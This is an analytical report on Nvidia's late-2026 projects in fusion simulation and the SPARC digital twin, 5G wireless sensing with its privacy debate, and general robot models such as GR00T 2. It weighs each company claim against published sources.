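| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Calculating how laser light travels at the National Ignition Facility | In development |
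| Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | Simulating instabilities that can disrupt fusion | In development |
| Savannah River National Laboratory | Modelling the fusion fuel cycle | In development |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems and others | Digital twin of SPARC | In development |

Better simulations of its targets would be useful to Pacific Fusion because it hasn't yet built the machine that will compress them. It broke ground in August on a $1 billion campus in Albuquerque, New Mexico, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026). Its electrical work is further along. POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (2026) describes progress with a prototype that Lawrence Livermore designed and built.

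Lawrence Livermore's own project with Nvidia concerns its lasers. Plasma around the fuel capsule bends and scatters the beams, and crossing beams can pass energy to one another. If one side of the capsule then receives more energy than the other, the capsule implodes unevenly. Researchers can compensate by changing the pulse shape, which is how the laser's power rises and falls over a few billionths of a second. Nvidia says faster calculations would allow more detailed simulations and help researchers refine these shapes. Inertia Enterprises plans to build laser fusion plants based on the facility's approach, so it could benefit from the same work, although EconoTimes mentions the company only as a co-developer of cuPlasma.

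Princeton studies instabilities, which start as small disturbances in a plasma and grow by drawing on its energy. In a tokamak, a severe instability can end confinement within thousandths of a second and send the plasma's heat into the wall. The laboratory also leads STELLAR-AI, a broader effort within the Genesis Mission that combines AI with detailed simulation. Nuclear News' *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research* (2026) links the effort to NSTX-U, Princeton's own experimental machine.

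Savannah River's work differs most from the rest because it concerns the fuel outside the hot plasma. Most of the tritium that enters a fusion machine leaves it unburned. A plant would have to collect it, separate it from helium and other gases, and feed it back in. The plant would also have to keep track of the tritium throughout, which is radioactive and seeps into metal.

### The digital twin of SPARC

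EconoTimes defines a digital twin as a computer model of a physical machine. Engineers often use the term more strictly, for a model that continually adjusts to match measurements from one particular machine. An ordinary simulation shows how a tokamak design should behave, while a digital twin in this stricter sense should also reflect a magnet that runs slightly warm or a wall tile that has worn thin.

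By the stricter definition, SPARC can't have a digital twin yet because it isn't running. Tom Looby, an engineer at CFS, calls the models the company used during design "Digital Twin Prototypes". In a conference summary, he writes that assembly has begun and that CFS is preparing for operations in 2027.

CFS began work on a digital twin with Nvidia and the German engineering company Siemens in January. Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026) reports that CFS hopes for a "user-friendly way to run simulations" and compare them quickly with experimental results. In October the government added support through the second phase of the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the CFS-led twin among 12 awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million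 each.

Antipov (2026) gives the most specific account of the plan in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*, a Russian trade-press article. SPARC will run in short pulses, and before each one physicists must choose the heating, the magnetic field and many other settings. The team wants the twin to forecast a full pulse in under 20 minutes, so that the results of one pulse can guide the settings for the next. After each pulse, the system would compare its forecast with the measurements and adjust later forecasts for the differences.

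The twin will combine three established programs with faster AI models. TRANSP follows how heat and particles move through the plasma over a whole pulse, M3D-C1 calculates large-scale instabilities, and XGC simulates turbulence, especially near the plasma's edge. Princeton is contributing simulation programs, data and computing power, according to a laboratory notice carried by Targeted News Service. Four national laboratories are taking part, along with Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the design-software company Synopsys and General Atomics, which operates the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego.

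The AI models could make the 20-minute target possible. Developers run a detailed program many times with different settings and train a neural network to predict its results. The network, called a surrogate model, then gives an approximate answer without solving the equations again. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* describes simulations that run "in milliseconds instead of months". That is a speed-up of more than a billion times, compared with 30 for cuPlasma, but the two do different jobs. cuPlasma still calculates the physics, while a surrogate can only imitate the results of earlier calculations. Faster simulation should therefore help surrogates too, by producing more training examples.

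Surrogates are least reliable in conditions unlike those in their training data, and SPARC is meant to create such conditions. Looby gives its design target as a Q of about 11. The helium produced by deuterium–tritium fusion carries about a fifth of the energy released and can deposit it in the plasma, so at that Q the plasma would heat itself more than twice as strongly as the external heaters do. The highest Q any tokamak has reached is about 0.67, set by the Joint European Torus in England in 1997. Data from older machines is therefore useful for training the twin on general tokamak behavior, but it contains very little about a plasma that mostly heats itself.

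The developers plan to try their methods on a working fusion machine before they connect the system to SPARC, so Antipov treats the 20-minute forecast as a goal. Nvidia's earlier twin with General Atomics is further along. Nvidia quotes Raffi Nazikian, who leads fusion data science at General Atomics, as saying that researchers can now test ideas "orders of magnitude faster".

### Problems that remain on the way to a power plant

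Some obstacles are theoretical, and faster computers may not remove them. In 1982, physicists found that a strongly heated plasma can suddenly start to hold its heat much better, entering a state they call H-mode. For more than 40 years they struggled to predict how much heating H-mode requires, even though the fastest computers became over a million times faster. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team at the Swiss university EPFL has published a model that predicts this reliably. The prediction matters to CFS because SPARC's target Q of 11 assumes that the plasma reaches H-mode.

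Other questions need experiments on a physical machine. *Digital Twin framework development for SPARC and ARC*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes SPARC's mission as closing "critical science and technology gaps" before CFS can design and operate ARC, its planned power plant. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers that it described as "validating the physics" of ARC. *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) also calls them "physics basis papers", which is the better term because peer reviewers can check whether the predictions follow from current knowledge, but only experiments can validate them.

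ARC will also be harder to observe than SPARC. According to the 2024 abstract, ARC is expected to have a "very sparse" set of measuring instruments, and digital twins could help operators infer what those instruments don't measure and could learn from a whole fleet of plants. This use of digital twins is probably the best long-term argument for the SPARC project. But with fewer measurements, ARC's operators would also find it harder to notice errors in their model, so CFS needs to find most of them while it still has SPARC's instruments.

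Fusion plants also pose engineering problems. Fast neutrons gradually damage the structure around the plasma, so engineers need to know how long each part will last. A plant that produced 1 gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, more than the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has done this at the scale of a power plant. Laser plants would also have to fire several times a second, with a new, very precisely made target each time, whereas the National Ignition Facility fires about once a day.

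By 2030, Pacific Fusion wants its demonstration machine to reach "net facility gain", which means releasing more fusion energy than the machine stored at the start of the pulse. This measure includes more of the input energy than Q does. The company says nobody has ever achieved it, according to World Nuclear News. Pacific Fusion would then still have to turn the heat into electricity, recharge the machine and repeat the shot reliably for years.

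## Mobile networks that connect robots and sense objects

Nvidia's wireless projects depend on equipment already on masts and rooftops across the United States. The company wants mobile operators to put its processors into that equipment, and on 1 December it presented two uses for the extra computing power. A network could run AI for nearby robots and cameras, and it could detect objects from the way they change radio signals, which is called wireless sensing. Nvidia announced both uses together, but its car-factory and stadium projects, as the company describes them, don't involve wireless sensing.

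### Sensing, radar and phone location

In wireless sensing, a receiver gets information from what happened to a radio signal on its way, rather than from the data the sender put into it. A lorry crossing a car park reflects some of the radio energy from a nearby base station, and a receiver can locate the lorry from that reflection, even if nobody inside has a phone. Engineers call this integrated sensing and communication (ISAC), because the network uses the same transmission to carry data and sense objects.

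Wireless sensing differs from locating a phone, which sends or measures signals itself and which the network can link to a customer. Sensing can locate anything that reflects enough radio energy, including a drone or a pedestrian, but the reflected signal doesn't contain an identifier.

Wireless sensing relies on the same physics as radar. A conventional radar has its own transmitter, antennas and frequencies, and uses signals designed to produce clear echoes. Base stations send signals designed for data, through antennas that point at customers, so they will usually make worse radars. Their advantage is that operators have already paid for the masts, the power supply and the right to use the frequencies. In August, the defence company Lockheed Martin demonstrated a drone detector called NetSense with Verizon and Nvidia. It ran on unmodified 5G equipment, according to *NetSense drone tracking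 runs on Verizon's existing 5G network* (de Looper, 2026).

### How an echo reveals a moving object

A base station covering a car park can transmit ordinary data and keep a copy of what it sent. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after one microsecond has come from an object 150 metres away. If the object is a car driving towards the station, each wave travels slightly less far than the one before, so the echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency, which is known as the Doppler effect. For a 3.5-gigahertz signal and a car moving at 10 metres per second, the change is about 233 hertz, or one part in 15 million. Several antennas side by side receive the echo at slightly different moments, and these differences give the object's direction.

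The data a base station transmits constantly changes its signal, which makes objects harder to detect from their echoes. In *Real-Time Symbol-Domain OFDM Radar in an OpenAirInterface 5G Base Station*, Saifullin, Ahmed and Alouini (2026) removed the data by dividing the received signal by it, which leaves only the effect of the surroundings. This works because the data is known. Their software then sorted the echoes into a "range-Doppler map", a grid with distance on one axis and speed on the other. A moving car appears as a bright spot, and the software reports spots that stand out from their neighbours.

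Most of the returning energy is clutter, unwanted echoes from buildings, parked cars and the ground. Stationary objects return the same echo every time, so software can subtract the average and keep what changes. Saifullin and colleagues found that this cut the clutter by 38 decibels, a factor of about 6,000, when the carrier frequency matched the radio's tuning steps, but left it stronger than before when they used an unsuitable frequency. Averaging does little about swaying trees or irrelevant traffic, because they move too, and AI may help most with this kind of clutter.

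Their base station had a nominal resolution of 2.57 metres in distance and 0.28 metres per second in speed. It would therefore detect two people walking together as one object, but it would distinguish even a slow walker from a wall.

Velayutham asks whether networks can sense while continuing to carry traffic. Saifullin and colleagues found no measurable loss of download speed with one commercial phone connected, which is encouraging, although a busy station serves far more phones. The radar could only use the bandwidth the station had allocated to data. Distance resolution equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, so halving the bandwidth would worsen it from 2.57 to about 5 metres. A security guard might need the system most at three in the morning, when there is little data traffic, and the operator would then have to transmit extra signals to maintain the resolution.

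### AI-RAN and Nvidia's wireless software

The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a mobile network that exchanges radio signals with phones. It consists of antennas and the computers that process their signals. Operators have traditionally bought specialised equipment for this, but an AI-RAN runs the radio processing and AI work on the same computers. TelecomTV's *Nvidia and US telecom leaders unveil the all-American AI-RAN stack* describes commercial 5G software from Cerberus ODC that handles both at once.

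The arrangement could save money because a base station needs enough computing power for its busiest hour and has spare capacity the rest of the time. It also puts AI models close to the people and machines using them. But the radio processing has to meet deadlines of around a millisecond, so it must take priority over AI jobs whenever the network gets busy. An operator would also have to find enough paying AI work near each mast to justify the GPUs.

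AI Aerial is Nvidia's collection of software for building, training, simulating and running such networks. One part does a base station's radio processing on GPUs. Another, Sionna, simulates how radio waves travel and how well a link or a whole network performs. A third is a digital twin for testing networks in simulation. Nvidia made the Aerial software open source about a year ago, but developers must still join a programme to get the complete digital twin. Velayutham (2026), in *How NVIDIA Open Source Tools Are Helping Researchers Build Next-Generation 6G Networks*, reports more than a million downloads and a tenfold rise in developer adoption over the past year. These figures are good evidence of interest among researchers, but little evidence of how many operators carry customers' calls on the software, since one developer can download it many times.

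Aerial Sense, new on 1 December, adds software, developer tools, datasets and sample applications for wireless sensing. In a technical post of that date, Nvidia (2026) describes four places where a developer can obtain measurements:

- the user's device, through a programmable software version of a phone,
- the distributed unit, a computer that does much of a base station's radio processing and offers more than 85 streams of data,
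- a system that combines radio measurements with ordinary or infrared camera images,
- the radio unit next to the antenna, which supplies raw samples of the signal.

Raw samples contain the most information but also require moving and processing the most data. The Taiwanese manufacturer WNC is contributing radio hardware for this approach, and VIAVI supplies equipment for testing the resulting designs. The distributed unit is probably the most practical starting point for now, because Nvidia already offers developers a toolkit for it. For the other three, Nvidia invites developers to sign up for updates.

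Developers can start without their own mobile network because Nvidia has published recorded measurements that they can replay through their programs. *Programmable GPU-Accelerated dApps for Real-Time Edge Inference and ISAC* (2025) describes similar programs that had already run on Nvidia's research equipment. That work shows that the approach functions on the company's own testbed, but it is not an independent check because several Nvidia engineers contributed to it.

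### The baseline for "up to 1.4x"

Nvidia's estimate of up to 1.4 times better detection accuracy almost certainly refers to NeuralMTI, its AI method for picking out moving targets. An AI-generated summary at the top of the technical post lists 41.2% better detection accuracy, 60.7% fewer false detections and 85 times less clutter power.

Velayutham compares the result with "non-accelerated" methods, which suggests that faster chips improved the accuracy. The summary's baseline is instead "traditional ISAC approaches", and the improvement is attributed to the algorithm. The summary's version makes more sense, because a GPU normally produces the same answer as a CPU, but faster. A GPU could still improve accuracy indirectly, by making a more demanding algorithm fast enough to use.

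Neither account names the traditional method or gives the number of targets, their distance or the surroundings. These conditions could easily change the result, because a single robot in an empty car park is a much easier target than a drone above a busy road.

The reduction in false detections may matter more to customers. If an older system raised 100 false alarms a night, a 60.7% cut would leave about 39. Guards would still be busy, but they would have more reason to take each alarm seriously.

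*Multistatic ISAC with Deep Learning-Based Clutter Suppression for 5G and Beyond* (2026), a study outside this announcement, examined networks whose transmitter and receivers are in different places. Its deep learning methods removed clutter substantially better than conventional ones and made fewer sensing errors in a variety of conditions. These results make an improvement like Nvidia's plausible, but they do not support the particular figure.

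Nvidia reports that its DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, produces a range-Doppler map in about 2.4 milliseconds, 11 times as fast as a CPU baseline. The larger GH200 chip takes 1.6 milliseconds, 17 times as fast. From either figure, the CPU's time works out at about 27 milliseconds per map, or about 37 maps a second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves less than 40 centimetres in that time, well below the resolution that Saifullin and colleagues achieved. A CPU might therefore be fast enough to follow traffic with one stream of measurements. The GPU's advantage should matter more when a station has to combine many antennas or run an AI model on every map.

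### The projects that sense

Booz Allen's pilot at government sites is the main American trial of sensing in Nvidia's December announcement. Because sensing and 5G run on the same computers, the pilot could show whether sensing interferes with 5G traffic. Nvidia has not published any detection results from the pilot.

Two other partners are still developing software. DeepSig's open programs will add real-time sensing to base stations, as part of the OCUDU Initiative, a project for open base-station software. Unikie's application will detect jamming, in which somebody transmits noise to block a network. It is meant to protect communications and doesn't need echoes from objects, because it detects the hostile transmitter's own signal.

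| Project | Place | Radio sensing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen's shared AI-RAN | 10 US government field sites | Yes | On trial |
| DeepSig's sensing programs | None named | Yes | In development |
| Unikie's jamming detector | None named | Detects interference, not objects | In development |
| Highway 9 Networks' private 5G for robots | A large US car factory | No | On trial |
| T-Mobile, Nokia and AEG's parking system | Dignity Health Sports Park, California | No, uses cameras | On trial |
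| Serve Robotics' robots for fans | Same stadium | No | On trial |
| Colosseum 2.0 | Northeastern University, Massachusetts | General 6G research | Planned |

### The projects that connect cameras and robots

At Dignity Health Sports Park, home of the LA Galaxy football team, AEG is testing a parking management system. Cameras film the car parks, T-Mobile provides the 5G service with Nokia's software, and a program from Vaidio analyses the pictures on Nvidia's Aerial RAN Computer. The program counts vehicles and maps free spaces so that staff can direct fans to them, and it can also spot a blocked emergency lane or a car going the wrong way. The cameras do all the sensing, while the network carries the pictures and provides the computer that analyses them.

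Serve Robotics has put robots that talk to fans on the same system. Velayutham writes that they converse "nearly 2x faster" than they would if the models ran in the cloud, but doesn't give the waiting time in seconds. A signal normally takes less than a tenth of a second to reach a distant US data centre and return, so if an answer takes a second or more, the shorter distance alone can't explain the gain. The local computer may also have been faster or less busy.

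In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $1 billion in Nokia for a stake of about 3%. If the stadium pilot helps Nokia sell AI-RAN equipment, Nvidia gains from its stake as well as from chip sales. Nokia also has good reason to promote its investor's products. T-Mobile's participation is therefore a stronger endorsement than Nokia's, though a pilot at one venue is a small commitment for a national operator.

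Highway 9 Networks, a wireless start-up, is testing its system at what Velayutham calls one of America's largest automotive manufacturing facilities, though the press release uses the plural "automotive factories". The factory has a private 5G network, which serves only that site. Nvidia's Cosmos models run on the same computers as the network and help mobile robots plan routes beyond their fixed paths. Robots can save battery power by leaving this work to the network, however their makers trained them. But they then need a reliable connection, and a robot that loses it mid-aisle must still be able to stop safely by itself. Nvidia reports no figures for battery life, journey times or stoppages, so the pilot's effect on the factory's output is unknown.

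### A larger testbed for 6G

Northeastern University already runs Colosseum, a machine for testing wireless systems without transmitting over the air. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built it for $20 million and later transferred it to the university. Northeastern University's *Colosseum* (2020) describes 256 programmable radios connected by equipment that imitates the paths signals take between them. Researchers can log in remotely and repeat an experiment under identical radio conditions, which is almost impossible on a real street.

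Colosseum 2.0 is meant to add far more AI computing. Northeastern and Nvidia plan to equip it with clusters of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems, Aerial RAN Computers and the open Aerial software. The university's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, says the partners "are building" it, but Velayutham writes that they "are planning to build" it. It is safer to call the project planned until one of the partners reports construction or installed equipment.

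Velayutham writes that researchers could simulate the country's wireless network in under two minutes. The United States has hundreds of thousands of antenna sites, so the simulation's value depends on how much detail it keeps. He also expects researchers to test new AI models on live networks in hours or days instead of months. Northeastern estimates that the facility could serve up to 3,000 researchers in its first three years. That would be a large user group for a wireless testbed, but the estimate covers only access, and showing that the facility makes research more productive would require evidence of what the researchers achieve with it.

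Operators have not yet settled on a business model for sensing. *Security, applications, management and protocols*, an unofficial guide to the records of the mobile standards body 3GPP, describes a study of how to charge for it. The first item in the study's objective is to identify business models, which the guide calls an admission that "nobody yet knows what is being sold". The technical standards were also unfinished in August, so companies that build on Aerial Sense today may have to change their products later.

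### Detecting people who carry no device

Mobile networks that sense objects by their radio reflections can detect people who aren't carrying phones. 3GPP's *Study on Security and Privacy Aspects of Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) acknowledges that networks could collect data in public and even private places "without the direct participation or awareness of the sensed object". The February draft proposes ten technical solutions, all for securing requests and connections. In one, a company that wants sensing results must prove its identity, and the network then checks the request against the operator's rules on restricted places and times. This could stop a stranger from ordering surveillance of a particular street, but residents would have no say because the operator writes the rules.

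The draft contained no solution for privacy itself. It left open whether 3GPP needed to provide one, since there might be mechanisms outside its standards. By December, 3GPP had agreed in the study not to specify a fix, according to *Nvidia opens up 5G sensing as standards body sets no privacy fix* (Kaur, 2026). There is a reasonable case for leaving much of this to lawmakers, since engineers can't decide, for example, when the police should need a warrant. But if the standards include no privacy functions, operators may find it expensive to add them once a law requires them.

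3GPP's study also covers only drones and other flying objects, and assumes that the network doesn't need to identify them. Companies are already testing other uses. *Samsung, Verizon complete first AI-powered ISAC trial* (de Looper, 2026) reports that the two companies completed a trial in Dallas in September that detected crowds with ordinary 5G signals. A rule written for drones offers little guidance on whether an operator may count the people at a protest.

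Günlü, Tomasin and colleagues (2026), in *ISAC Privacy*, warn that future networks at higher frequencies may infer detailed information about people, including bystanders. They point out that this problem goes beyond keeping messages confidential. A person's body changes the signal even when the data is encrypted. In *Unconsented Sensing*, Sedrati (2026) criticises the standards bodies for relying overwhelmingly on technical remedies and proposes a framework that also covers governance. CADE's *ETSI unveils first key insights into 6G sensing and communication integration*, written from the perspective of civil-society groups, calls for safeguards, consent mechanisms and transparency in the standards from the start.

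Consent will be difficult to arrange. A phone can show its owner a question and store the answer, but a passer-by without a phone can't receive the question or refuse. Operators could still set limits that don't depend on individual consent, such as excluding homes, deleting raw measurements quickly and reporting only the number of people in an area.

Supporters of sensing can reply that radio records much less than a camera does. This argument is strong for networks like the one Saifullin and colleagues tested. At its resolution of 2.57 metres, a person appears only as a moving dot. A car park operator who replaced cameras with such a system would probably learn less about each visitor, which could improve privacy.

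The argument gets weaker as the technology improves. A channel of 400 megahertz, which 5G allows at its highest frequencies, gives a distance resolution of about 37 centimetres. Software can also analyse the small frequency changes caused by moving limbs or rotor blades, and Saifullin and colleagues' system already supports this. An operator could attach a name to a moving dot by matching it with the phone travelling alongside it. Aerial Sense includes tools for combining radio measurements with camera images, and a system that uses them records everything the camera does as well as the radio data. People can usually see a camera, but they can't tell by looking at a mast whether it is sensing.

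Rules for operators also wouldn't cover everyone who might use the signals. The 3GPP draft describes an attacker who sets up a separate receiver and picks up echoes of the operator's transmissions. The attacker transmits nothing, so the operator is unlikely to detect the attack. 3GPP had not yet established whether this attack is feasible. If it is, an attacker could use any base station as a radar transmitter, even if its owner had never switched sensing on.

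## Robots for farms, factories, warehouses and hospitals

The robots on Highway 9's factory network are an example of what Nvidia calls physical AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world. Most factory robots don't use it. A typical welding arm repeats a programmed path thousands of times a day, to within a fraction of a millimetre. It needs almost no sensing because the production line delivers every car to the same spot. When the car's design changes, an engineer has to reprogram the arm.

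A general robot model is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bracket in the box", and works out the movements itself. It can cope with a bracket lying at an odd angle, and the same network can learn to fold towels or control a different robot. But it is slower and less precise than a fixed program, and its failures are harder to predict. A factory that makes the same part a million times is usually better off with an arm that runs a fixed program. General models suit work that varies too much to program, most of which people do today.

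### From simulation to a working robot

Nvidia supplies models, training software and computers to companies that make robots. It does not make robots itself, as Liang (2026) notes in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*. The four main parts of its platform are Cosmos, Isaac, GR00T 2 and IGX Thor (杨).

Cosmos is a family of world models, which are neural networks that generate or predict video of physical scenes. Developers use it to produce training data, for example by turning one recording of a workbench into many versions with different lighting and clutter.

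Isaac is Nvidia's software for building and training robots. One component, Isaac Sim, simulates a robot and its surroundings, so the robot can make mistakes without damaging real objects. Another, Isaac Lab, trains thousands of simulated robots in parallel by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software makes successful actions more likely.

GR00T 2, the general robot model, turns what a robot sees into actions. IGX Thor is an industrial computer that runs such models on or near the robot. It has been generally available since March. Many robots instead carry a related module, Jetson Thor.

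The company MicroAGI used several of these parts to teach a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Docca, 2026), reports that MicroAGI's AI agents created and calibrated simulated workspaces in Isaac Lab, where GR00T 2 practised before controlling the real arm. If the simulated cable doesn't bend like a real one, the robot learns movements that fail outside the simulation. Isaac Lab 3.0, released in November, therefore works more closely with Newton, a physics engine that calculates how objects, including cables and cloth, move and collide.

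Docca reports that the new version trains robots up to 2.5 times as fast as Isaac Lab 2.3 on one benchmark for handling objects by sight. The older version used a different physics engine, PhysX, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Newton rather than other changes.

### Which parts are open

Nvidia calls the whole platform "open", but the terms differ from one part to another. Isaac Lab and Newton are open source, so anyone can read, change and share the code. Developers can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the licence may limit how they use them, and the training data may stay private. IGX Thor is a product that customers have to buy.

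GR00T 2 was only partly open when Nvidia introduced it on 9 November. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that Nvidia had published 100,000 hours of training video, about a quarter of the human video in the training set, and planned to release the weights and code in December. By 18 November the company still hadn't named a licence, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*. The licence will determine whether robot makers can sell products that use the model. Nvidia (2026) already described GR00T 2 as open in its model announcement of 1 December. A similar release to that of an earlier version, GR00T N1.7, is plausible. That version has public code and, according to Blockchain News, a licence for commercial use.

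Like the CUDA-X libraries, free robotics software helps Nvidia sell chips. In October the company added a reference humanoid, a standard robot design that others can build on. Rojas (2026) says in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* that the aim is to draw more industrial robot makers into a single set of software.

### How GR00T 2 learns from people

Data for training robots is scarce. The usual way to collect it is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Each hour of data takes a person and a robot at least an hour to record. Videos of people using their hands are much easier to collect, but they contain no motor commands, so a model that only learns to predict commands can't learn much from them.

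GR00T 2 avoids this problem by simultaneously predicting the robot's next movements and what the camera will see next. Nvidia calls this a world action model. When a person in a video pushes a plug into a socket, the model can still learn what the scene should look like afterwards. The reported training data consists of about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled experiment, increasing the amount of human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. The progress score includes partly finished tasks, so the share of tasks completed may have been lower.

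Nvidia also tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. Its average success rate was 40% without any demonstration, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and the extra training took about half an hour on one high-end gaming GPU. If these results hold in ordinary workplaces, a small manufacturer could teach a robot a new job in an afternoon.

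Docca writes that, without demonstrations, the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. A task counts even if the robot succeeded once and failed every other time, so the 40% average is a better guide than this 80% figure to what a user would see.

Skills transferred less well between different bodies. One robot learned a chemistry task, lining a funnel with filter paper and wetting it, only from human demonstrations and succeeded 65% of the time. An arm that learned from demonstrations with a handheld gripper assembled a toy truck 60% of the time.

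### The toy-assembly test

In Nvidia's best-known test of GR00T 2, a robot assembled three kinds of toy. With a reasoning agent supervising, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on each toy, compared with 71% to 84% when GR00T 2 worked alone. 易 reports 97 or 98 successes in 100 supervised attempts per toy.

The agent plans the task and checks progress, while GR00T 2 does the grasping and inserting. If a part falls or the work stalls, the agent can use other tools to deal with the problem and then continue. The improvement is much too large to be luck, though 97 successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 92% to 99%.

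A working shift is a much harder test. If the robot attempted one toy a minute for eight hours, it would fail on about 14 of 480, and somebody would have to clear up after each failure. A product with more steps would fail more often. If each of 20 steps succeeded 97% of the time and nobody corrected the failures, only 54% of the products would come out right.

The success rate also counts toys that the robot dropped and picked up again. That hardly matters with a toy, but a factory might have to scrap a dropped circuit board. A factory manager would also want to know how long each toy took, how often a person had to reset the scene, and whether performance held up as the grippers wore down. 易 concludes that the model has not yet been shown to run stably for long periods in complex industrial settings.

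### Results from other models

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) identifies the robots as Apollo 2 humanoids from the US company Apptronik and puts the trial at 200 tasks. If that means 200 attempts, about eight failed. The success rate is slightly lower than Nvidia's, but the result is better evidence about factory work because it comes from real production lines. The trial was still a proof of concept, and the two tests are too different to show which model is better.

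General-purpose language models can now control robots too, and they are improving quickly. 易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

Speed is the main weakness of these models. In an Nvidia study from October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in another simulated benchmark but took an average of 18.56 seconds to work out each action, which is too long for a robot that is losing its grip on a box. GR00T 2 Turbo, a lighter version of Nvidia's model, takes about 0.124 seconds on a Jetson Thor inside a humanoid. The difference in speed is a good reason to combine a slow reasoning model with a fast action model, as Nvidia did in the toy test, but faster language models would weaken the case for a separate action model.

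### The partners and their robots

Agility Robotics has the strongest evidence of everyday use. Its two-legged robot, Digit, carries plastic totes in warehouses and parts in factories. Nvidia's customer story *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes how Agility trains Digit with Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab and has deployed it at the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler. In November 2025, about 17 months after signing a commercial agreement with GXO, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. That is still a small workload, averaging around 200 totes a day, which a person moving one every 20 seconds would match in just over an hour.

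Nvidia says Boston Dynamics has built Jetson Thor into its humanoid robot, Atlas, to improve navigation and handling. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to use Atlas from 2028 at a car factory near Savannah, Georgia. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics announced that it would work on AI models for Atlas with Google DeepMind, a competitor of Nvidia.

Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company backed by Nvidia, makes a general model meant to control many kinds of robot. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists it among the developers already using Nvidia's latest robotics technology. Blockchain News reports that Skild AI and Foxconn have put two-armed robots on production lines for Nvidia's Blackwell systems, but it describes the work as chip manufacturing. Foxconn assembles servers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, so the report is weak evidence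 of what the robots do.

Docca writes that Foxconn is also "applying" GR00T 2 to server manufacturing. This may mean that Foxconn has gone further than a laundry-robot company, which is "testing" the model, and Siemens, which is "evaluating" it. But Docca doesn't name the factory or the task, and Nvidia had introduced the model only three weeks before the Washington conference, so it is safer to describe Foxconn's use as a trial.

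The work would be demanding. Takahashi reports that Foxconn will build nearly 500 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers a month in Houston. Each rack holds 18 computing trays, so the plant would need about 9,000 trays a month. If robots handled every tray and failed on 3% of them, workers would have to deal with about 270 trays a month, many holding expensive processors.

Aigen makes solar-powered robots that recognise weeds and remove them without herbicide. *AI robots fill in for weed killers and farm hands* (AFP, 2025) describes one working in a Californian cotton field. Rovex, a Florida company, is building robots to move patients' stretchers through hospitals. Its work is separate from the autonomous medical robots in Nvidia's healthcare project.

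| Partner | Robot and task | US site | Nvidia technology | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aigen | Wheeled robot that weeds fields | A cotton farm in California | Robotics platform, parts not specified | In use |
| Agility | Digit, which carries totes and parts | Flowery Branch, Georgia (GXO); Cheraw, South Carolina (Schaeffler) | Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | In use |
| Boston Dynamics | Atlas, a humanoid for factory work | Near Savannah, Georgia | Jetson Thor, simulation | In development; regular factory work planned from 2028 |
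| Rovex | Robot that moves hospital stretchers | None named | Robotics platform, parts not specified | In development |
| Skild AI | Model for many robots, including two-armed assembly robots | None named | Simulation and training software | On trial |
| Foxconn | Automation of server manufacturing | None named | GR00T 2 | On trial |

### "Safer robots"

Nvidia writes in its press release summary that its platform helps partners "build safer robots", but doesn't state what they are safer than. The firmest evidence of safety is for the computer, IGX Thor. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"*, reports that it has received safety certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, but doesn't name the standard. Certificates for industrial electronics often refer to IEC 61508, which limits how often a safety function, such as an emergency stop, may fail.

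An outside certificate is useful, but it covers only one component, so a certified computer can still control a robot that is too heavy to work near people or one that holds a knife. A separate standard, ISO 10218, covers industrial robots and how companies install them, including fences, speed limits and distance from workers. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, so much depends on how carefully each employer assesses the risks.

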